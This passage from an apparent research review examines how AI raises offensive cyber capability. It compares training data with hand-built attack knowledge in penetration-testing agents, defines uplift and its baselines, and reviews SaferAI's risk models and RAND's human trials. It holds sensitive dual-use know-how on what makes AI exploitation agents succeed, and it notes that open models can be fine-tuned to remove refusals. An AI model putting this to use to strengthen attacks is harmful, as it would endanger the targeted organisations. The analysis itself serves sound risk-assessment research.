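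Old exploits may be necessary for the skill, but they can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out within months of each other, and the amount of public exploit writing can't have grown much in between. Yet Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working Firefox exploit, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Something else must have changed, whether general ability, as Anthropic believes, or training that the company has not described.

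Buchanan and colleagues were right in 2020 that few large public datasets existed for research on cyber operations. General web text turned out to be a workable substitute for much of that missing data, although nobody had assembled it for that purpose. It makes little practical difference to an attacker whether the need for data disappeared or other people met it.

Which targets are at risk could depend on where a model's skill comes from. Pretraining can only supply what people have written down, and they have written far more about popular browsers and web software than about the control system of one factory. If a model's skill depends heavily on that writing, it should do much worse on obscure systems, and an attacker would again have to find data about them. If the skill is mostly general, the attacker might need only a manual and a copy of the program.

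## Hand-built knowledge in place of training data

Someone who knows how an attack works can write that knowledge into a program instead of collecting examples for it to learn from. The written knowledge substitutes for training data if a system with more of it reaches the same success rate on the same targets as a system trained on more examples. The password guessers come close to meeting this condition. At 100,000 guesses, Hashcat's hand-written rules matched about as many passwords as PassGPT+, which had trained on 9.5 million passwords.

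Whether it is worth writing knowledge by hand depends on how much training each hour of work saves. This is hard to estimate from published experiments because researchers usually count the training examples but rarely record the hours spent writing.

### Giving a learner part of the answer

Zennaro and Erdődi (2020), in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, gave reinforcement-learning agents several kinds of prior knowledge. The agents used the same Q-learning rule as Schwartz's and kept their estimates in a table. They lost 1 point for each attempt and gained 100 for capturing the flag. The challenges were heavily simplified simulations in which an exploit was a single action that worked if aimed at the right place.

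In the simplest challenge, a server has 64 ports (numbered entry points for network services), and one of them leads to a service with a known flaw. The agent can scan the server or try the exploit on any one port. The best strategy is to scan first and then attack the port the scan reveals. A person could write this as a one-line rule, but an agent without the rule needed about 200 rounds of practice to discover it.

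A harder challenge had four ports, five kinds of service and four possible input names. Zennaro and Erdődi estimate the number of possible situations as

2¹¹ × N³ × V × M

for N ports, V services and M input names, which comes to about 2.6 million. They used lazy loading, which adds a situation to the table only when the agent first meets it. After a million rounds, the table held about 350,000 situations, or 13% of the estimate. This saved memory but probably no practice, since an agent learns nothing about a situation it hasn't met, whether or not the table has an empty row for it.

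For a challenge set on a website with two to six files, the researchers used state aggregation, which treats similar situations as the same one. The agent therefore learned a single strategy for all the files instead of one for each. Its table stopped growing at about 180 entries, and after training the agent captured the flag in eight to ten steps, close to the minimum possible. State aggregation should also reduce the practice needed, because whatever the agent learns on one file applies to the others. The researchers did not run this challenge without state aggregation, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

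To measure how much imitation helped, they returned to the server challenge and gave agents 100, 200 or 500 demonstrations of successful attacks, followed by 100 rounds of practice. They then compared these agents' average reward with that of an agent that had only practised.

| Demonstrations | Practice needed to match them without any | Practice saved per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 2,000 rounds | about 19 rounds |
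| 500 | about 100,000 rounds | about 200 rounds |

The saving per demonstration in the first row is 2,000 rounds minus the 100 that the imitating agent also practised, divided by 100 demonstrations. Each demonstration seems ten times as useful in the second row, mainly because the agent without demonstrations was improving so slowly by then. It needed another 98,000 rounds to get from the lower reward to the higher one, which was still far from the best possible.

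If a person needs five minutes to record a demonstration, 100 of them would take a little over eight hours. They save 1,900 rounds, which a fast simulator could run in seconds or minutes, so recording them would waste time. On real machines, at a minute per round, those rounds would take about 32 hours. Recording 500 demonstrations would take about 42 hours and save 69 days of rounds on real machines. The five minutes is a guess, because the demonstrations stood for a "hypothetical" human attacker and the paper doesn't report how long they took to produce.

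### 57,296 examples or 41 rules

*GAIL-PT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested how the number of examples affects an agent that attacks Metasploitable 2, a practice machine deliberately built with many known flaws. The agent saw five facts about a service, such as its version, and chose one of 593 Metasploit payloads. Each example paired these facts with a choice that had worked. During training, a second neural network learned to tell the examples from the agent's choices, and the agent earned more reward when its choices resembled the examples.

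The researchers tried 10,000, 25,000, 40,000, 55,000 and 70,000 pairs, with 200,000 rounds of training each time. The agent took full control of the machine more often as the number of pairs rose to 55,000. With 70,000, it did only slightly better and training took longer, so they settled on 57,296. With these examples added, DeepExploit's learning method succeeded 75.7% more often over the same number of rounds.

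According to the abstract, the researchers collected the pairs manually. According to the method section, however, a program saved them automatically whenever an already trained model carried out a successful attack. On Metasploitable 2, that model was DeepExploit. The "expert knowledge" was therefore mostly training data recorded from another program. In the tests on simulated networks, there was only one best route to record, and the researchers enlarged that set by repeating the same pairs.

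Metasploit could exploit only 11 kinds of service on the practice machine, so the final set had about 5,200 examples for each kind. A person could have listed the same matches in a short table.

*PentestChain* (Patel, Almaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-built map of 41 entries, each linking a port and a piece of version text to a Metasploit exploit and payload. If an entry matches what a scan finds, the program runs that exploit. If nothing matches, it prompts a language model for a suggestion and checks that the suggested exploit exists. The model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, and the user needs no training data.

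Patel and colleagues report 12 confirmed exploits on Metasploitable 2, although their detailed account of one run lists only five services where the program opened a working session. Their success rate isn't comparable with GAIL-PT's, because Chen, Hu and colleagues counted repeated successes during training. But both systems attacked the same machine with exploits from the same library. Choosing among those exploits is simple enough that a few dozen typed rows could evidently replace much of what GAIL-PT learned from tens of thousands of examples.

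The map was less useful on other targets. On a more modern Debian Linux server, the program found three services and seven catalogued flaws, one of them critical, but no rule matched them and it gained no access. On a Linux machine full of vulnerable web applications, the map selected three exploits, including EternalBlue, which attacks Windows. The results table lists three confirmed exploits for that machine, so "confirmed" may include matches that never worked.

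Patel and colleagues expect that a small model would rarely succeed without the map. They plan to test this but hadn't when they published, so their results don't show how much the model and the map each contribute.

### The same model with and without scripted tools

Of the other studies that made this kind of comparison, *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect. The researchers built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines and gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the goal of reaching important machines or data. When the model typed its own commands, with instructions written with an expert's help, it succeeded in three networks. It succeeded in 37 when it only chose tasks, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and expert-built programs carried them out.

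Scripts alone would not have been enough. Caldera, a free tool with more than 1,000 scripted actions, largely failed on the ten networks where the researchers tried it. Models typing their own commands had the opposite weakness, and completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks. Combining the two let the model decide what to do next while the scripts did it reliably. Smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks with this help. (Incalmo also keeps a record of the machines and passwords the attacker has gained, so not all of the improvement comes from attack knowledge.)

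Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, found a smaller gain on 104 short web challenges. Giving an agent a standard way to use 38 security tools, along with reference material on common attacks, raised its success rate from 54% to 68%. The same addition made no difference on a network of five machines.

Their review of 200 failed attempts by older agents suggests why. In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or the knowledge to use it. In the rest, it had what it needed but planned badly, for instance by forgetting a password it had found earlier or spending too long on a dead end. Better tools fixed 68% of the failures on the short web challenges but only 21% of those on the network. Singer and colleagues may have done better on networks because their programs handled whole tasks and kept the records, which left the model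 with less to plan.

Sometimes the missing knowledge is very basic, such as which Metasploit modules exist. In tests of *APT-Agent* (2026), a language model made 53 calls to Metasploit modules, and 16 of those calls were to modules that did not exist. A component that corrects such mistakes fixed 10 of the 16. The agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs with this component and 50 of 70 without it.

Written advice seems to matter less than working tools, at least for a strong model. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalysed an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF challenges with the same tools but different amounts of guidance. It succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts with 55 lines that only described the tools, and in 39 of 45 with 4,147 lines of attack templates, lessons and instructions. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the model had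 little room to improve. The researchers suggest that precise feedback from the tools already provided much of the information in the guidance. Weaker models may benefit more, since write-ups used as hints in CTF-Dojo helped two of them.

Some of this hand-built help also loses value when a better model comes out. Deng and colleagues ran five agent designs on the web challenges. The designs solved 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with the newer GPT-5, so the worst design with GPT-5 slightly beat the best one with GPT-4o. The gap between best and worst shrank only from 12 percentage points to 9, though the researchers emphasise that the designs became more alike.

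*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes a similar result from a February 2025 experiment. Training had already given the models enough knowledge to attack a realistic company network without supplied background material, though their results varied from run to run. In such cases, writing that knowledge out by hand saves no training data.

### Where written knowledge stops helping

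A rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. PentestChain's map depends on the version text that a service reports, so the map misses a server that hides or falsifies this text, even if it covers the server's flaw.

Specialised knowledge can also make a system worse at other tasks. One of the five designs that Deng and colleagues tested, Cochise, contains attack methods for Windows company networks. With GPT-5, it took over two of the five machines on such a network, while each of the other designs took over one. On a mixed set of 13 practice machines, however, it managed only four, compared with seven or eight for the others, and it stayed at four with every model they tried. Similarly, the gains from specialised systems mostly stayed within narrow types of task in a study by He and colleagues.

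Written knowledge can also mislead a model. In one challenge from the experiment that Chacko and colleagues reanalysed, a program's response time reveals the secret. Claude failed all three attempts without guidance and succeeded in two of three with attack templates. When the researchers added lessons from earlier sessions, it succeeded in only one of three. The logs show that the lessons steered it towards symbolic execution, which doesn't suit this kind of problem. Three attempts per condition are too few to measure how much harm the lessons did.

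Agents trained on demonstrations can also learn only techniques that human testers already know, whereas practice with rewards can lead to new ones, as He and colleagues point out. Zennaro and Erdődi accept a similar trade-off. Their demonstrations made the agent less likely to find a strategy that differed from a person's.

They also describe a version of the port challenge with 16 ports, in which the defender sometimes notices a scan and moves the vulnerable service. If the defender notices every scan, scanning before attacking becomes useless, and the agent ends up guessing. A hand-written program would keep scanning until somebody changed its rule, but an agent that keeps learning can discover that scanning no longer helps.

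Keeping rules current takes repeated work. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, separate the one-time cost of connecting a security tool to an automated system from recurring costs such as maintenance. Patel and colleagues give no figures for PentestChain's upkeep, so the times in this example are invented. If each of its 41 entries took 15 minutes to write, the map would take about ten hours to write. At two hours of updates a month, total maintenance time would exceed that in the sixth month. Trained models go out of date too, but a user can often make up for that by supplying a description of the new flaw.

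According to *SoK* (2026), a review of reusable skills for AI agents, people can check hand-written skills before using them and know who is responsible for them. Success rates don't measure these advantages, but an attacker who gets only one chance at a target may care more about them than about covering many kinds of flaw.

### When the model writes the script

A model can also write the exploit script that people would otherwise build by hand, and people can then run it without the model. Fang and colleagues put the cost of a successful GPT-4 exploit at $8.80. At that price, sending an agent against 1,000 identical servers would cost $8,800, while having it write one reusable script would cost $8.80 plus very little for each run. Running the script takes no training data and little skill. Once the script exists, an AI company can't stop people from using it by refusing requests for exploits.

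There is little evidence that models can do this reliably. VulnCheck found that much of the AI-generated exploit code posted in 2025 was fake or didn't work. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) describes the closest large test, an attempt to automatically convert 1,825 public exploit repositories into ready-to-run packages with manuals. The process produced both a package and a manual for 63.51% of them, or about 1,159.

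That figure counts finished packages, whether or not they work. In a separate test on common, well-supported flaws, the process packaged 89.1% of the exploits, and the exploitation success rate was 63.3%. People had written all of the original exploits, so the process saved only the work of setting them up, which still helps an attacker who can't adapt published code.

Models have a mixed record at writing reusable guidance for themselves. Chacko and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a test with 84 tasks in 11 subjects. Guidance written by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while guidance written by models lowered it by 1.3 points. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) also found no reliable benefit from model-written guidance in 7,560 runs on data-science tasks.

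*OpenSkill* (2026) reports much better results with a more elaborate automated method. The table gives success rates on the cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench.

| Model | No guidance | Written by the model in one go | OpenSkill's method | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 18.8% | 44.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 20.8% | 52.5% | 42.5% |

Asking a model to write down what it knows added almost nothing for Opus 4.6 and may have hurt GPT-5.2. OpenSkill's method more than doubled both models' success rates, and with GPT-5.2 it beat the human guidance. But SkillsBench averages only about eight tasks per subject, so a single task could move these scores by more than ten points. The scores also cover cybersecurity in general and don't show how much the guidance would help with writing exploits.

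Every script has to be tested, usually by running it against a copy of the target. People needed hours to prepare each application in CVE-Bench, while a language model set up the much simpler CTF-Dojo challenges almost instantly. If models can do the same for real applications, an attacker could have them write and test scripts with very little human work.

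## What uplift means and what it is measured against

The uplift from a model that can write and test exploits is the difference it makes to a particular attacker:

U = Y(AI) − Y(B)

Y is an outcome the attacker cares about, such as the number of companies broken into in a month. Y(B) is that outcome when the attacker has only the baseline, meaning the best alternatives to the AI. Y(AI) is the outcome when the same attacker has those alternatives and the AI. Some researchers measure uplift as the ratio of Y(AI) to Y(B) instead of the difference.

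Uplift differs from a model's capability, which is what the model can do in a test with no attacker involved. The success rates in CVE-Bench and ExploitGym measure capability. A model that exploits 60% of the flaws in such a test gives no uplift to someone who already has an equally good model. A much weaker model could still give a beginner considerable uplift by explaining one error message. Uplift can also be negative, for example if the AI produces fake exploits that waste the attacker's time.

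People don't use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. One from RAND covers any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it means the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which is a change in capability under the formula above.

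### Choosing the baseline

The same AI can provide a large or small uplift depending on the baseline. In an invented example, a script kiddie breaks into 20 companies a month with a new AI model.

| Baseline | Companies without the new AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No help at all | 0 | 20 |
| Internet search | 1 | 19 |
| Internet search and scripted tools | 2 | 18 |
| All of these and an open-weight model | 16 | 4 |

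Which row to use depends on the question. A company that wants to know what its new model would add should use the last row, because attackers can already download the open-weight model. Someone asking how much AI as a whole has changed hacking should use the third row. The first row has little practical relevance because attackers have the internet.

Real studies also use different baselines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether an unreleased model helped non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, compared with internet access. The researchers recruited 527 teams and tried to balance earlier experience with language models across their three groups, since practised users may get more out of a new model. For chemical and biological threats, OpenAI has instead used a fixed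 baseline, the tools available in 2021.

"Internet access" is a vague baseline for hacking, because the internet includes Metasploit, Exploit-DB and, by now, many AI models. If people in the comparison group don't know that Metasploit exists, the uplift attributed to AI may include help they could have got from Metasploit for free.

### One AI, three attackers

Suppose three attackers who already have the internet and scripted tools get the same AI. In one month, software makers patch ten flaws that have no public exploit, and the AI can write working exploits for six of them. These numbers are invented.

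| Attacker | Companies broken into without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Hours of work per new exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie | 2 | 20 | 18 | 10 | Couldn't write one; now 2 |
| Criminal content with old exploits | 400 | 410 | 10 | 1.025 | Didn't write any; now 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 40; now 4 |

The script kiddie gains the most because the new exploits work on companies that had fixed all the old flaws. The new exploits add few victims for the criminal because most of the companies with the new flaws also have old ones.

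The expert could have written the exploit anyway, so the AI mainly saves time. Suppose this expert works 160 hours a month, writes one exploit, and spends 24 hours inside each company looking for documents and staying hidden. The AI saves 36 hours, which is enough for one more company. The speed could matter more if it lets the expert reach companies before they install the patch.

The last two attackers swap ranks depending on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. Neither figure measures harm, which also depends on who the victims are, and the expert's one extra victim might be a weapons manufacturer. Small gains also add up if thousands of criminals make them. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that cybercrime causes damage through many separate incidents, while AI companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large ones.

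### The marginal risk of open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as how much the model increases the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

An open model can add risk even if it is no more capable than existing closed ones. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request or ban a user. Anyone can fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals and run it where its developer can't monitor its use. The developer also can't recall the copies.

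Their framework has six steps, which work as follows for an imaginary open-weight model that turns security patches into exploits:

1. Specify the threat, for example unskilled criminals who attack small companies that are slow to install patches.
2. Work out the risk without the open model. These criminals already have public exploits, and perhaps closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as automatic updates and firewalls.
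4. Give evidence of what the model adds, ideally by comparing similar people with and without it.
5. Consider how hard the added risk would be to defend against, for instance whether these companies could patch faster.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse in early 2024 and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought this risk was low in some cases, such as automated vulnerability detection, but expected it to change as models and defences improved. Their low estimate is now badly out of date as a guide to exploits, since it came before GPT-4's results on one-day flaws and long before Mythos Preview.

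The framework also doesn't define how much added risk is too much. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that it sets out the steps of an assessment but no exact criteria. Two people could therefore agree on all six steps and still disagree about whether to release the model. The framework is mainly useful for finding the source of a disagreement, because earlier studies often covered different steps and made different assumptions.

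### From test scores to dollars

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to estimate the harm in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that AI companies set limits on what their models can do without measuring the resulting risk, which also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied that paper's method to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

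The first step was to choose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. They range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs. In the most detailed scenario, ransomware groups of about ten people exploit a flaw in a small company's public web application, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand money.

Next, they estimated the yearly harm without useful AI. For the ransomware scenario, they multiplied the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack:

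10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, because the attack fails if any step fails. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They gave the attackers a 65% chance of spreading through the network, a 90% chance of collecting the data, a 90% chance of staying in contact with their malicious software and an 80% chance of encrypting the files. These four steps reduce the overall chance to 42%, and the remaining steps reduce it to 6.4%.

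The damage consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. As a check, the researchers scaled the ransoms up to all groups of this kind and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This check doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up about four-fifths of the damage in the model.

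To measure how capable the attackers' AI was, the researchers then used Cybench, the set of professional CTF challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and described each AI by the hardest task it could solve.

Nobody has data linking these scores to actual attacks, so the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts. A typical question was how likely a certain attacker would be to complete a certain step with an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five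 different experts.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from the range this expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. The results of 100,000 runs show how likely different amounts of harm are, according to the experts.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation draws from a curve with an average of

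(a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert's curve runs from 5 to 100 groups and peaks at 10, its average is about 24. The highest value can therefore more than double the average without changing the best guess. This matters because Murray and colleagues calculate uplift from averages.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

The models distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the increase in an attack's chance of success:

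Efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI / chance of success at baseline

Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attempted attacks:

Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, at baseline)

If AI raises the chance of success by 50% and doubles the number of attempts, harm triples, as long as the damage per attack stays the same. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. There is no formula for it, so the researchers looked for it by comparing scenarios with small and large targets.

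The best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, which requires no exploit. Phishing and data theft using bought passwords had the two largest volume uplifts. Efficacy rose in every scenario except state espionage and data theft using bought passwords. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than less skilled ones.

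Ransomware showed little sign of target uplift. The number of groups attacking small companies rose, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. Among power companies, AI drew relatively more attackers towards large targets, but successful attacks rose less on large targets than on small ones.

Expected harm fell in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder attackers who were already skilled. But Claude also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the highest values lowers the average, so some of the fall is probably an artefact.

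The next table gives Claude's estimates for ransomware against small companies, with the most likely value first and the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets. The last column is for a hypothetical AI that can solve everything in both tests.

| | Baseline | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
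| Yearly harm | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The first two rows imply a volume uplift of 1.3 for the AI of October 2025 and 2.2 for the stronger AI. These figures are rough because they use the most likely values rather than the averages.

The baseline in the last row isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, so the apparent lack of uplift from the AI of October 2025 is misleading. The baseline is a simple multiplication of best guesses, while the other two are the peaks of very lopsided distributions, whose averages are much higher. The ranges are more informative. The top of the middle range is about 200 times the bottom, while moving to the stronger AI only about doubles the most likely harm.

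The models also suggest a limit on what better exploits alone can do for these groups. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely estimate of the chance of getting into the company's network was 66%. Some of the human experts thought an AI able to solve the harder exploitation tasks could raise this to nearly 100%. In a model that multiplies the chances of success at each step, that would raise the overall chance to only about 1.5 times what it was, and the attackers could still fail at later steps.

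Better exploits might not bring in many new groups either. Some of the experts thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was being accepted. LockBit, a well-known operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code, though victims may be less likely to take an unknown group's threats seriously.

### How far to trust the numbers

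The results depend heavily on guesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. One of them gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the one scenario that both estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than Claude did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. The other eight scenarios rely on Claude alone, so the uplift reported for them may be too low.

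In a discussion of SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one critic suggests it would be better to ask experts directly how much damage a new model will do. Experts may agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, and the organisers' formula would then hide that disagreement. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may have a different scenario in mind when answering a broad one. It would like to try both approaches.

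A better defence of the method is that its predictions can be tested. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing like that happens, people can look for the faulty assumption. However, SaferAI has not yet compared the models with records of real attacks, and it advises against basing decisions directly on the numbers. For now, the models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting losses.

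The test scores were also already out of date at the time of the study, because the published BountyBench results didn't include the newest models. Ranking the tasks by difficulty causes problems too, because models don't solve them in order. The best system on record had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To place it on the scale, the researchers added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

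Because the experts estimated the harm at several levels of difficulty, assessing a newer model requires only new test scores, not another eight weeks of interviews. Once a model solves the hardest task, however, the scale no longer distinguishes it from stronger ones. The estimates for an AI that solves both tests are probably a better guide to late 2026 than the estimates for October 2025. SaferAI plans to add more realistic tests and evidence from real incidents.

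Uplift is also hard to measure because the baseline keeps changing as AI becomes an ordinary tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in a comparison group may use AI without permission, which makes the measured uplift too small. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large total change. If the script kiddie in the earlier example went from 2 companies to 20 over five releases, each release would add fewer than four on average and might not look alarming on its own.

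Researchers can deal with this by reporting uplift against both a fixed baseline and current tools. Murray and colleagues use a world without useful AI as their fixed baseline, and base it mostly on data from before 2024. OpenAI's 2021 baseline also has the advantage of being fixed. But a fixed baseline gets harder to test every year, because fewer people have never worked with AI and nobody can recreate the internet as it was in 2021.

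Finally, defenders can use AI too, but the risk models leave this out by holding defences constant. BIS, the international organisation of central banks, says it is still unclear whether AI's recent jump in hacking ability will help attackers or defenders more. The critic of SaferAI's models adds that attacks may multiply if they become very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money will improve their defences. SaferAI accepts that its models don't capture these reactions well.

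Defenders won't all gain equally, though. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many companies spend little on security because attackers have so far had too few skilled people to target them. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so this protection disappears. These companies are also poorly prepared to respond. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

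Murphy and Stone also cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which more investment by both sides favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. A large technology company might therefore use AI to find and fix flaws in its software before anyone exploits them, while a small manufacturer with old software faces more attacks and has nobody to install patches.

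## Trials of people with and without AI

SaferAI relied on experts' estimates of how much AI would help an attacker. A more direct method is to give the same hacking tasks to people with and without AI and compare their results. A randomised trial assigns access to AI at random, so the most skilled or motivated people are unlikely to end up mostly in one group.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early, non-randomised comparison of this kind, which Meta ran with 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security and half were technical staff from other fields. Everyone spent an hour on a practice attack without a language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither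 difference was statistically significant, so either could easily be due to chance. None of the novices finished a whole attack.

Because everyone used the AI second, the novices may have improved just by practising for an hour. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from the AI, since some sessions ran over into people's meetings and some volunteers let the model finish long answers to leave the observers a complete record. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is more than two years old and people could use it only as a chatbot.

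### RAND's trial of 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a larger and better-designed trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half got AI tools, and the other half were in control groups without AI. The trial focused on attackers below expert level, so the participants ranged from novices to technical people, a few of whom had some background in cybersecurity.

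The AI users had chatbots from OpenAI (o3 and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7), and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They made up three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack.

AI made no clear difference to how many people completed a whole chain. The estimated uplift was generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

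A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gain precisely. As an invented example with a gain of about that size, suppose 12 of 40 novices completed the chain without AI and 19 of 40 did with it. The true effect could then plausibly be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 39. Detecting an 18-point gain reliably would take about 110 novices in each group. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less precise, because it combines the uncertainty of two such estimates. Aguirre and colleagues call it "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

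If nearly everyone in both groups fails the harder chains, the trial can't show whether AI brought people closer to finishing them. It does show that the chatbots of 2025 didn't enable most people like the participants to complete those attacks, even with eight hours to work on them.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. This could matter outside a trial, where a beginner who gets stuck in the first half hour may give up. They therefore advise security teams to expect attackers who persist longer.

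Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would raise the AI group's average time, and the 2.2 figure would understate the speedup.

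### Progress short of a complete attack

Counting only complete attacks hides partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues counted steps instead. They designed eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt, split each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those who had code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so some benefit is likely, but it could be very small.

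A second analysis looked at each task separately and then combined the eight results. The estimated chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it was 59%, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval runs from 46% to 72%, so the result isn't significant. The two analyses don't really contradict each other, since eight tasks are very few to generalise from.

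Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of that gain may be a statistical effect. If participants were ranked on their attempts without AI, some would have ranked low because they had a bad day, and they would probably have done better next time anyway.

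Another partial skill is reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from only its compiled version. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs of similar difficulty to analyze. Each person analyzed one program, chosen at random, with help from a language model, usually one from the GPT-4o generation, and the other without. This design avoids the main flaw in Meta's.

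Basque and colleagues scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken. Novices scored about 98% higher with AI and reached the experts' level, while the experts' scores barely changed. Some experts lost time to false reports of vulnerabilities.

The 98% figure is questionable. It comes from a rise from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (both rounded), but the same paper elsewhere gives the unaided novices' rate as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. Dividing by time also favors people who stop early, since someone who understands half as much in half the time gets the same score.

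### The same challenges with an agent

RAND soon revisited its own trial. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when processes stopped responding.

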